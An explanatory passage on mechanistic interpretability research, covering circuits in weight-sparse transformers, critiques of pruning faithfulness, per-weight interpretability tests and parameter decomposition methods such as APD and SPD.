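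A circuit that reaches the target loss with every other node fixed at its average activation is sufficient for the task. The circuits were also necessary, because performance collapsed when the researchers ablated only the circuit. Necessity is better evidence than sufficiency here, since the pruning directly optimizes for sufficiency. Even so, Drori later found cases where a pruned circuit doesn't work the way the full model does.

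### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit described earlier is the clearest example. It comes from a model with 118 million parameters, including those set to zero. OpenAI trained this model with a slightly older version of the method, according to the notes to its code release, *circuit sparsity*. In this task an opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, `("` or `('`, and the model has to predict `")` or `')`.

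The 12 nodes and 9 edges work as follows:

- **Edges 1 and 2** lead from the residual stream to two neurons in the first MLP. The token embeddings already use one channel for double quotes and another for single quotes. Each neuron reads one of these channels, so one neuron detects double quotes and the other detects single quotes.
- **Edges 3 to 6** lead from the two neurons to two new channels, with each neuron writing to both. Suppose the double-quote neuron has a value d of 1 at a double quote and 0 elsewhere, and the single-quote neuron has a value s that works the same way. In simplified form, one new channel receives d + s, which is positive at any quotation mark. The other receives d − s, which is 1 at a double quote and −1 at a single one.
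- **Edge 7** leads from the d + s channel to a key in an attention head in layer 10. The query at the end of the string has a constant positive value, so the head attends wherever the key is large, which is at the opening quotation mark.
- **Edge 8** leads from the d − s channel to a value in the same head, so the head copies the type of quotation mark.
- **Edge 9** leads from this value back to the residual stream at the end of the string. A positive result favors `")` and a negative one favors `')`.

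The head can attend mostly to the opening mark even in a long string, because softmax amplifies differences between scores. If the mark scores 6 and 49 other tokens each score 0, the mark receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 49), or about 89%, of the attention.

Gao and colleagues also checked some of these claims on ordinary code. Fixing the query at a constant value raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147, so treating the query as constant is a reasonable simplification. The channel that edge 9 writes to was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. But they picked this channel as a good example, and not every node in the circuit has such a consistent meaning.

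The two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 edges in total, including the 9 in the circuit. The researchers are therefore optimistic that someone could have found this circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

### Counting brackets

A harder task is to close a list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it contains another list. The model for this task has 475 million parameters. Its circuit starts with a value channel that is active on every opening bracket. An attention head in layer 2 attends about equally to all tokens, so it computes the average of this channel. With 20 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.1. A second head, in layer 4, attends to a fixed alternative (an "attention sink") unless the average passes a threshold. When it does, the head promotes `]]`.

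This explanation predicts two mistakes. An unmatched bracket in a comment should raise the average and make a flat list look nested. In a long nested list, the average should fall, since two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05. The full, unpruned model made both mistakes, and dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. A badly wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict this, so these results support it more strongly than the ablations do.

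Gao and colleagues did some simplification by hand to get the version of the circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges. For example, they removed a later attention layer that mostly amplifies the average, and scaled up the original signal instead. On ordinary code, replacing that layer's contribution with a linear function of the earlier signal raised the loss by 0.0007, while deleting it raised the loss by 0.004. The circuit's main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the simplified version have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task.

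The researchers also partly explained how a model tracks whether the variable `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's work, and the researchers chose them because they looked simple.

### Circuit size, sparsity and scale

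Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model that had about the same loss on ordinary code. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task loss.

That comparison probably favours the sparse model somewhat. It counts residual stream entries as nodes in both models, but there is little reason to expect an individual entry in a dense model to mean anything. Using different directions as nodes might give the dense model smaller circuits. The result still shows that the sparse model's own units are much better for describing its behaviour, which was the purpose of the training.

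The average circuit is also much larger than the string-closing one. In the experiments on scale, circuits averaged several hundred to a few thousand edges before any manual cleaning, in models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights.

In a model of fixed total size, having fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gives both better predictions and smaller circuits. A wider model has more places to put each weight, and the same number of weights is spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer connections. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

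Circuit size is only one measure of interpretability. One might expect a node that stands for a simple concept to need only two values, on and off, so the researchers also forced every node in each circuit to take one of two values and measured how much performance fell. In contrast to the circuit size results, models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, although the results were noisy. Some nodes failed for good reasons. For example, one node in the bracket circuit has three levels, which represent being outside a list, inside one or inside two.

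In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated the comparison with models trained on short stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one for matching a pronoun to a name and for working out which of two people a pronoun refers to. Only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits for telling questions from statements, and the difference was smaller. So the basic result extends beyond Python, but not to every task.

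### Why sparse models cost so much

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability, because AI chips are built for dense matrices. Their fastest circuits load a rectangular tile of a matrix, of up to 128 by 256 entries, and multiply all of it at once, including the zeros. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a tile of that size has about 33 nonzero entries out of 32,768. These entries are scattered, so almost no tile is empty and the chip can skip almost none of them.

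A program can handle the nonzero weights one at a time, but it has to use slower parts of the chip. On Nvidia's H100, the fast circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues found that using the slower parts takes less time than using the fast circuits when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. Chips also have a special mode for matrices with two zeros in every group of four entries, but it at most doubles the speed.

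Training is also inefficient in ways that sparse multiplication wouldn't fix. Choosing which weights to keep requires computing an update for every weight, including those at zero, which means multiplying two mostly dense matrices. The optimizer also stores running averages for all the weights. Early in training, the model is still dense. Finding the largest entries takes significant time, and many neurons die, which wastes capacity.

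The researchers think better software could reduce some of this overhead, and they mostly prioritized running experiments quickly over writing efficient code. But they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, even on custom chips, because sending each weight separately to the right place takes extra wiring. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested custom code on a different kind of sparse model, which had 2 billion parameters and got its sparsity from an L1 penalty. The code made training about 22% more efficient, which is useful but very small compared with a factor of 100.

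### Bridges to a dense model

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways to address the inefficiency of training sparse models. One is to find more efficient training methods, and the other is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models.

Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at the second using bridges. They train a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model with the same number of layers. Before each attention layer and MLP, a bridge translates between the two models' residual streams. Its encoder, a linear map followed by AbsTopK, turns dense activations into sparse ones, and its linear decoder turns sparse activations into dense ones. A bridge is in effect an SAE whose features are the channels of another working model.

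The sparse model and the bridges train together on the usual next-token loss plus three other terms:

- the error of each bridge when it predicts one model's activations from the other's;
- the KL divergence from the dense model's predictions when the early layers are dense and the later ones sparse;
- the same KL divergence when the early layers are sparse and the later ones dense.

The last two terms are meant to make the layers interchangeable. A model with 4 layers has 8 places where the computation could switch between sparse and dense parts. Ideally, training would cover all 256 mixtures, but in practice it covers only those with a single switch.

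To test the result, the researchers changed one channel in the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense one. If the channel has value v on the real prompt and v′ on a matching prompt with the other kind of quotation mark, they add

α(v′ − v)g

to the dense model's activations. Here g is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel, and α goes from 0 for no change to 1 for the full change. When they did this for the type of quotation mark in a double-quoted string, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they used a channel for lines that begin with words like `if` or `while`. This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, as though the line had been `while True`, but the effect was weaker.

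These tests show that the two channels correspond to directions that affect the dense model's output. They are weaker evidence about the dense model's circuits, because changing an SAE feature can have the same kind of effect, and neither test checked whether the sparse model's edges have counterparts in the dense model. Both models were also very small, and the researchers chose the channels by hand.

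Sparse and dense models also tend to have high losses on the same tokens. In a talk, Gao reported a correlation of 0.93 between their losses on individual tokens, compared with 0.94 for two dense models with different random initializations. This is encouraging, but models can have similar losses without using the same methods.

### Cheaper ways to get sparse circuits

OpenAI released its sparse models, making it easier for others to build on the work. Drori's code for *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* adds the pruning and bridge training that OpenAI's release lacked, and trains about three times as fast. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights in models from both projects. For 10% to 15% of the nonzero weights, they could reliably describe when the weight matters,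 compared with 1.5% or less in dense models.

Other researchers use the training rule with a looser limit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) mainly studies models with 75% of their weights at zero, a level chosen partly to keep the circuits readable. These models are useful for comparing ways of finding circuits, but they are far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models, where only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero.

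Starting from a trained model saves far more computation. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, factored GPT-2's weights into sparse matrices and matched the loss of a weight-sparse model using less than 1% as many training tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a dense model's attention sparse. In GPT-2, only about 40–50% of the new circuits overlapped with the original ones. The researchers don't count this as a failure because they wanted the model to reorganize itself. However, the new circuits are therefore a poor guide to the original model.

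Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made neuron activations sparse instead of weights. They trained small models with very wide MLPs on children's stories, allowing only a few neurons to be active at once. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which 8 can be active on each token. In an automated test of how well a description predicts when a neuron is active, its neurons scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing.

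The loss L in these models followed a simple rule:

L ≈ 1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream, and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times wider cancels this out. That widening is small compared with a hundredfold increase in computation, though the rule comes from models with only five layers.

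The circuits are also small. For 14 of 15 prompts, fewer than 50 neurons recovered at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave its answer, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. But each circuit covers a single prompt, while OpenAI's circuits have to work for a whole task. The method also makes the nodes easier to read but helps much less with the connections, because the weights are still dense and a neuron can have thousands of weak connections that matter on other prompts.

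Because the neurons that make up each MLP output are known, the model can also be used to test other tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on one layer and compared what each found with the neurons' output directions. The average similarity to the closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, where 1 is perfect. This supports the earlier argument that a method should use information about the computation as well as the activations.

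### Larger circuits

When Gao and colleagues announced their work on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, asked how the work could scale to larger circuits. He gave the example of "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions", which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

The paper offers partial answers. One is to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for patterns that recur at every size. If dense models share these patterns, researchers would know what to look for in more capable systems. Another is to train a bridged sparse model only on text that involves a particular concern, such as deception or the pursuit of goals, instead of trying to explain everything. This would take less computation and comes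 closest to what Kokotajlo asked about, but the researchers haven't tried it.

Even if training were practical, the circuits might be too large for people to read. The parts that close a string have 41 edges to the rest of their model, while those that count brackets have 283, or 1,500 including everything the short account leaves out. Both tasks are simple for a programmer. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be enormous and suggest that other AI systems may have to interpret them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that can't be described simply.

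Gao and colleagues could not scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

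## Whether pruned circuits reflect the model

A pruned circuit shows that a few nodes can do a task when everything else is fixed, but the full model may do it another way. Pruning searches a huge number of combinations, so it could find nodes that work together only once the rest are pruned. Drori had reason to suspect this because image-recognition researchers had already used similar masks to get good performance from networks with random weights.

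In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori trained three weight-sparse models and a dense one, each with only two layers, on 2 billion tokens of short stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but the comparison is rough because they had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights, compared with 1.4 million in the dense model.

The circuits also looked convincing. One circuit distinguishes questions from statements using an attention head that copies a value, which is positive for question words such as "do" and negative for pronouns such as "you". The head attends more to earlier tokens, so its output depends on word order. For example, if the values are 1 and −1, and the head gives 70% of its attention to the earlier word and 30% to the later one, the output is 0.4 for "do you" and −0.4 for "you do". Drori then ran four tests of whether circuits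 like this describe the full model.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori invented a task that the model had no reason to learn, which was to predict "when" after text with a female name and "is" after text with a male name. For example, "when rita went to the woods," should be followed by "when". Drori pruned the model without changing its weights and found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The circuit had to make the target word more likely than every other word in the vocabulary.

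The real pronoun task, where "he" or "she" has to match the name, needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori found this somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for a nonsense task. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ possible circuits of that size, so it may not be surprising that one of them does something useless. A small circuit with a low loss is therefore weak evidence that the model performs the task at all. Comparing each circuit with the one that pruning finds for a nonsense task on the same prompts would be more informative.

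One reader compared such results to searching through scrap metal until something works as a screw, which wouldn't prove that you can't learn a screw's purpose from its shape. That is fair, but a circuit's size and loss don't show whether training formed the circuit or the pruning search merely found parts that work.

### Lost attention patterns and changed nodes

In one circuit for the pronoun task, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. But the circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so every token gets the same score there and the head attends equally to all of them.

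The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. If the value is 7 on the name and 0 on the other six tokens in a prompt, the average is 1, so the head still passes on the gender. Drori says the full model couldn't have used this shortcut, presumably because the head's other value nodes would have copied information from every word. Anyone reading the circuit would miss how the model finds the name, which is a crucial step.

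Other nodes changed their meaning after pruning. Drori found three examples:

- One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full model.
- Another detected the gender of the first name in the prompt and used it to choose between "him" and "her". In the full model, its value at the last token didn't depend on the first name.
- A third separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one.

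Pruning can change what a node appears to represent, because a node adds up many inputs and pruning removes most of them. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to a node on any name, and another subtracts 1 on female names. In the full model, the node is 1 on male names and 0 on female names. If pruning deletes the first neuron, the node becomes 0 on male names and −1 on female names. The weights into the node are the same as before, but a researcher who looked only at the pruned model would describe the node differently.

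A similar change can occur when people prune a model just to make it smaller. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons, choosing them by the size of their weights. The pruned model still had all 26 attention heads in a well-known circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. But the heads that normally promote the right name now suppressed it, and the model preferred the right name only 17.7% of the time.

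### Circuits that follow the wrong rule

The clearest failure involves prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". For pruning, Drori used only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. On these prompts, matching the first name's gender and choosing the opposite of the second name's gender both give the right answer. The two rules disagree when the names have the same gender. If the second name is also male, as in "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule still gives "him", but the second gives "her".

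The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender prompts and 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts, so it must mostly rely on the first name. Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they contained only the wrong rule.

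The drop from 0.89 to 0.81 suggests that the second name has some influence in the full model, so these circuits may exaggerate a minor part of its computation rather than add a new one. They would still badly mislead anyone who used them to predict the model's behavior. Runs with identical settings also produced circuits that behaved very differently on new prompts, which is worrying.

The bracket-counting circuit predicted two of the full model's mistakes, but Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits this closely.

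Part of the problem is that pruning compares the circuit's predictions with the right answers rather than the model's own predictions. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of image models, points out that this rewards a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes. Training the circuit to match the model's predictions would remove that reward and rule out nonsense tasks, but it would not rule out the wrong pronoun rule if every training prompt had names of opposite genders.

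### How normalization helps small circuits

Normalization can also make a small pruned circuit look good. Just before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream vector by the vector's overall size. Deleting nodes makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining signal has a larger effect on the logits.

Suppose 100 nodes in the full model each add 0.05 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 5, and the vector's size is 10. After normalization, the signal is 0.5. A circuit with only 10 of these nodes adds 0.5 in total, but if deleting everything else reduces the vector's size to 1, the signal after normalization is still 0.5. The circuit therefore seems to match the full model with a tenth of the nodes.

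To prevent this, Drori ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the divisors from all its normalization steps and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be only 0.05. Circuits had to be much larger to reach any given loss, so the smaller circuits had relied heavily on normalization to amplify weak signals. Gao and colleagues' method also rescales the logits after pruning, which can likewise make a weak signal look strong.

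Freezing the divisors had mixed effects on the pronoun rule. The circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the model with a residual stream of 3,072 entries but worse in the model with 1,024, which surprised Drori. Luck may explain this, because Drori searched for good pruning settings once per model and task and then used them for all 100 runs, so a poor choice would have affected every run. Drori still thinks freezing is right in principle, but it clearly doesn't make circuits faithful by itself.

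### Zero and mean ablation

Drori used zero ablation instead of Gao and colleagues' mean ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits. With mean ablation, the circuit for the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. In hindsight, Drori thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits and that choosing the method that gave the smallest circuits had been a mistake. A commenter on the post, however, had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits than zero ablation.

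Mean ablation hides the contribution of nodes with constant values. If a node has a value of 3 on every text, mean ablation leaves it at 3, so the circuit still receives that value even when it doesn't include the node. Zero ablation sets the node to 0, so a circuit that depends on the node's value must include it.

The choice of ablation therefore affects which behavior the circuit explains. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* gives the example of predicting which of two people's names should come next. If the averages come from prompts that all end in a name, mean ablation isolates the parts of the model that pick one name over the other. With zero ablation, the circuit must also include the parts that lead the model to produce a name at all. The difference is smaller when the averages come from general text, as in Gao and colleagues' work.

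Zero ablation hides how far the pruned model is from its normal state, because it removes constant signals that later layers may need. Setting nodes to zero probably also shrinks the residual stream more than setting them to their mean values does, which would increase the boost from normalization. This may be one reason Drori's circuits were so small.

A node's average value can also be unnatural. For example, a node that is 1 inside double quotes and −1 inside single quotes has an average near 0, which normally means that the text is outside a string. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that zero and mean ablation can both produce circuits that show how the model compensates for the damage instead of how it normally works. Its method replaces a node's value with its value on a slightly altered prompt, such as one with the pronouns swapped.

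In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that swapping values between paired prompts made good scores easier to get but left the circuits incomplete. The paired prompts in their set-or-string task use the same variable name and differ only in the variable's type, so swapping values does not affect the nodes that copy the name. The method therefore overlooks those nodes, even though the model depends on them.

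Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, requires that any node outside the circuit can take any value it has on ordinary text without changing the result. It also requires that nodes that supposedly mean the same thing be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully pass this test, and that the requirement on outside nodes was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

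They argue, however, that putting the model in an unnatural state should hurt a circuit far more often than it helps. That seems right for a circuit chosen in advance. But pruning tries many circuits and keeps the ones that do well in that state, so it can select the rare cases where the unnatural state helps.

Drori also tried measuring faithfulness more directly, by separately ablating each node in the full model and checking how many of the 20 most important nodes were in the circuit. Every circuit did poorly. But the missing nodes were often active on nearly every input and had no obvious meaning, so they may only keep the activations in their normal range. Drori therefore doubted that this was the right measure.

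### Leaving some of the other nodes on

In a comment on Drori's post, Bushnaq reported similar problems with circuits built from parameter decomposition. When every node outside the circuit is off, pruning only has to make the circuit work in that one situation, and it can do this by choosing which nodes to delete so that the remaining errors cancel.

Bushnaq proposes ablating a random subset of the nodes outside the circuit and leaving the rest running, or having an optimizer find the subset that maximizes the loss. A circuit would then have to work regardless of which other nodes were active. In the pronoun circuit with equal attention, switching other value nodes back on would probably mix in information from the whole prompt and expose the shortcut. Bushnaq adds that there would no longer be any need to freeze the normalization divisors.

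In the adversarial version, Bushnaq's group makes the optimizer choose one subset for a whole batch, because if it could choose a new one for every prompt, it might break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. Bushnaq and colleagues also use adversarial ablation as a training loss when they decompose a model's weights. Bushnaq didn't report trying the remedy on Drori's models.

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but makes no claim about whether training models with sparse weights is a good idea. The tests used much smaller models than OpenAI's and a different kind of ablation, so they don't show that the string-closing circuit is wrong. But they still matter, because the main numerical evidence that sparse models are easier to understand is that pruning finds smaller circuits in them. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning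 algorithm to optimize for it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

Drori guesses that attribution graphs are more faithful, because the method for pruning them doesn't directly minimize the loss on a task. Drori would like someone to look for prompts where the graphs make badly wrong predictions.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also study a weight-sparse model without pruning it or choosing a task. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters across all the text a model normally processes. They compared a sparse model from OpenAI, a sparse model and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, which is also dense.

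For each weight, they ran the model with and without it and found the tokens where removing it changed the predictions most. A language model looked at these examples and wrote a short Python function that guesses, from the nearby tokens, whether the weight matters at a given position. To test the function, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the function returns "true". A second test restored it only where the function returns "false". The two scores are

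recovery = 1 − (L_true − L) / (L_none − L)
inverse = 1 − (L_false − L) / (L_none − L)

L is the original model's loss and L_none is the loss without the weight. L_true and L_false are the losses when the weight is present only where the function returns "true" or "false", respectively. A good description has high recovery and a low inverse score.

For example, removing one weight in OpenAI's model raised the average loss by 0.00042. The weight's description was "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". Restoring the weight only on those tokens undid the whole increase (a recovery of 100%), while restoring it only on all other tokens undid none of the increase (an inverse score of 0%).

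To count as interpretable, a weight must have a recovery of at least 75% and an inverse score of at most 25%, and its description must apply to no more than half of all tokens. A function that picked 40% of tokens at random would fail because it would score about 40% on recovery and 60% on the inverse.

Because this method changes one weight and leaves the rest of the model running, its results can't depend on the absence of thousands of other nodes. But it does involve a search, in which the language model wrote 100 functions for each weight and the researchers kept the best. Since that function might fit by chance, they scored it again on ten separate samples of text that the language model hadn't seen.

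The strictest measure, the robust rate, counts a weight as interpretable only if its score on new text passes the threshold and is reliably better than that of an uninterpretable weight. The rate was 15.0% for OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% for Drori's, compared with 1.5% for Drori's dense model and 0.4% for Pythia-70m. In the sparse models, 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across samples of text, compared with only 47% in Pythia-70m, where whether a weight seemed interpretable therefore depended heavily on the choice of text.

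The abstract gives a higher figure, 12% to 31%, for the share of weights in sparse models that are interpretable, evidently using a looser standard than the robust rate. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, consistent with a single check on new text. The robust rates are a better guide because repeated sampling eliminates most of the apparent successes in dense models. Sparse models score well above dense ones on every version of the measure.

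Individual weights can also show more than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in OpenAI's model is active on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, some of which respond to single digits and others to two-digit or three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron for verbs of speech has positive weights for words such as "said" and "whispered" and negative ones for "thought" and "believed". However, 66 of this neuron's 86 input weights had effects too small to analyze.

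Even a good description covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Testing weights one at a time also misses weights that can compensate for each other, because removing either one might change little. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that weights of zero need no explanation, so most of a sparse model's parameters are interpretable if zeros count, but counting them does little to explain the computation. In a model where 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9% of the weights would count as interpretable before anyone had examined the nonzero ones.

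At least 85% of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description. One possible reason is that many have effects too small to distinguish from numerical noise, and weights with larger effects were more often interpretable. Another is the choice of language model, which changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points.

Other weights may have a simple role that the Python functions can't express. The functions can use only tokens up to eight positions away, so they can't easily test whether a word refers to a person or track something across a long text. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best score rose from −0.98 to 0.83 (1 is perfect) when the functions could use up to eight earlier tokens as well as the current one.

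The rates are therefore a lower bound, but nobody knows how far they would rise with better descriptions. Some of the remaining weights may serve several unrelated purposes. Gao and colleagues found that some concepts in their circuits were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

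## How parameter decomposition splits weights into parts

In an ordinary trained model, one weight may serve several unrelated purposes, each of which may involve thousands of other weights. Parameter decomposition addresses this by writing the weights as a sum of parts. A weight of 0.7 might consist of 0.5 from one part, 0.3 from a second and −0.1 from a third, and each part also contributes to many other weights. The aim is to choose parts so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. Goodfire hopes that such parts will be the "atoms" of a network's computation.

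Parameter decomposition leaves the model unchanged and trains only a description of its weights as a sum of parts. Any sum of these parts is a set of weights that the model could have had, so the description stays within the model's architecture. A transcoder, by contrast, is a different and much wider network.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the framework with the example of a model that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across several neurons and layers, but together they would form one part. Removing that part should change the output only on text that calls for the fact. On other text, the part may have no effect because it reads a direction that is absent from the activations, or because the neurons it feeds are off.

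### Four requirements

The current version of the method has four requirements:

- The parts add up to the model's weights.
- The model needs few of them on any input.
- Any set of parts that includes the needed ones gives the same output as the full model.
- Each part is simple.

The first requirement, that the parts add up to the model's weights, ties them to the model itself and should also prevent feature splitting. Suppose a layer only applies one linear map. A transcoder can keep replacing its features with narrower ones and become sparser each time, although the layer hasn't changed. In parameter decomposition, the number of parts can't grow as freely because they have to add up to the map.

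The second requirement keeps explanations short. The individual weights also add up to the model, but explaining an output would usually involve most of them. The fourth requirement rules out treating the entire model as a single part, which would satisfy the other three.

The third requirement is the least obvious. To show why it matters, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that is a lookup table. Each text in the training data gets a made-up part that gives the model's output on that text but has nothing to do with how the model works. A final part equals the model's weights minus all the others, so the parts add up to the weights, and every text needs only one of them. But if the parts for other texts are also switched on, they interfere and change the output, so the decomposition fails the third requirement.

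Meeting the requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains how a model closes brackets and another explains how it chooses pronouns, the two sets together should still do both.

The requirement affects which parts count as needed. Suppose that part A raises a logit by 2 on some text and part B lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would pass if A and B were among them. But removing only A lowers the logit by 2, and removing only B raises it by 2, so both count as needed on that text.

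### Picking parts with gradients

Braun and colleagues called their first version attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It starts with C parts, each as large as the whole model, and runs the model twice in every training step. The first run uses the original weights θ and estimates from gradients how much removing each part P_c would change the output:

A_c(x) = √((1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x) · P_c)²)

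Here fₒ is one of the model's d outputs, and ∇fₒ(x) lists how much that output changes when each weight is nudged. The second run uses only the sum of the k parts with the highest scores. Training then minimizes

‖θ − Σ P_c‖² + β D(full model, top k parts) + α Σ |λ|^p

The first term makes the parts add up to the weights, and D measures how far the output of the second run is from the original. The last term keeps the active parts simple by reducing their rank, which is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. The numbers λ are the singular values of a part's matrices, which measure how strongly the part acts along each of these directions. When p is below 1, the last term pushes the small singular values to zero.

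Braun and colleagues derive the last two terms from the length of a description. Naming one of C parts takes log₂ C bits, and describing what it does takes another α bits per rank. With 1,024 parts, naming one takes 10 bits. If the model always uses two rank-one parts together, describing them separately takes 20 + 2α bits, while describing them as a single rank-two part takes 10 + 2α, so it is better to merge them. If the model never uses both on the same input, merging them wastes α bits every time it uses either.

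APD takes a lot of memory because every part is as large as the model. For a model with a million weights, a thousand parts contain a billion numbers. APD is also sensitive to k, which researchers have to choose before they know how many parts the model uses per input. In one toy model that needed one part per input on average, setting k to 1.28 spread some computations over several parts, while setting it to 1 more often put two computations into one part.

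Gradients can also give the wrong scores. If an attention head gives nearly all of its attention to one token, a small change to the weights hardly changes where it attends, so the gradient is close to zero. Removing the part that makes the head attend to that token could still change the output completely.

### Rank-one subcomponents and random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-sized parts with subcomponents, each of which belongs to one weight matrix W:

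W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c, so for an activation vector a it outputs (v_c · a)u_c. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, describing a subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

This method, SPD for short, replaces the gradient scores with learned causal importances. For each subcomponent, a tiny network takes v_c · a and outputs a value g_c between 0 and 1, which is its prediction of how necessary the subcomponent is on that input. The software then multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

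m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. If the causal importance is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If it is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, so the subcomponent may disappear, remain or shrink. An importance of 0.95 allows a reduction of at most 5%.

Training requires the masked model to match the original's output, both with masks on every matrix and with masks on one matrix at a time. It also requires the subcomponents to add up to the weights, and it penalizes the sum of the g_c^p. The penalty pushes the importances towards zero. If an importance falls too low, random masks remove something the model needs, and the output error pushes it back up.

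Raising feature values to a power p above 1 would not work as a sparsity penalty in an SAE, because splitting a feature would lower the penalty. With p = 2, a feature with a value of 1 has a penalty of 1, while two copies with values of 0.5 have a total penalty of only 0.5. SPD applies the power to importances instead. If a needed subcomponent is split in half, the model still needs both halves, so each has an importance of about 1 and the total penalty doubles.

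A layer that passes on a two-dimensional vector unchanged shows how random masks penalize superfluous subcomponents. Its matrix is the identity, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two subcomponents are enough, one to copy each entry. The layer needs both for the input (1, 1). A third subcomponent, with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), could handle that input alone, because it maps (1, 1) to itself. A fourth, equal to minus the third, would keep the sum of all four equal to the identity. Each of the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) would then need only one subcomponent, provided that the others were off.

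But random masks don't always keep the two extra subcomponents off. On the input (1, 0), a mask will sometimes leave the diagonal subcomponent on and remove the one that cancels it. The diagonal subcomponent then adds (0.5, 0.5), so the output is (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). Training could prevent this error by marking both extra subcomponents as needed, but that would raise the importance penalty, so training does better without them.

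### Toy models with known answers

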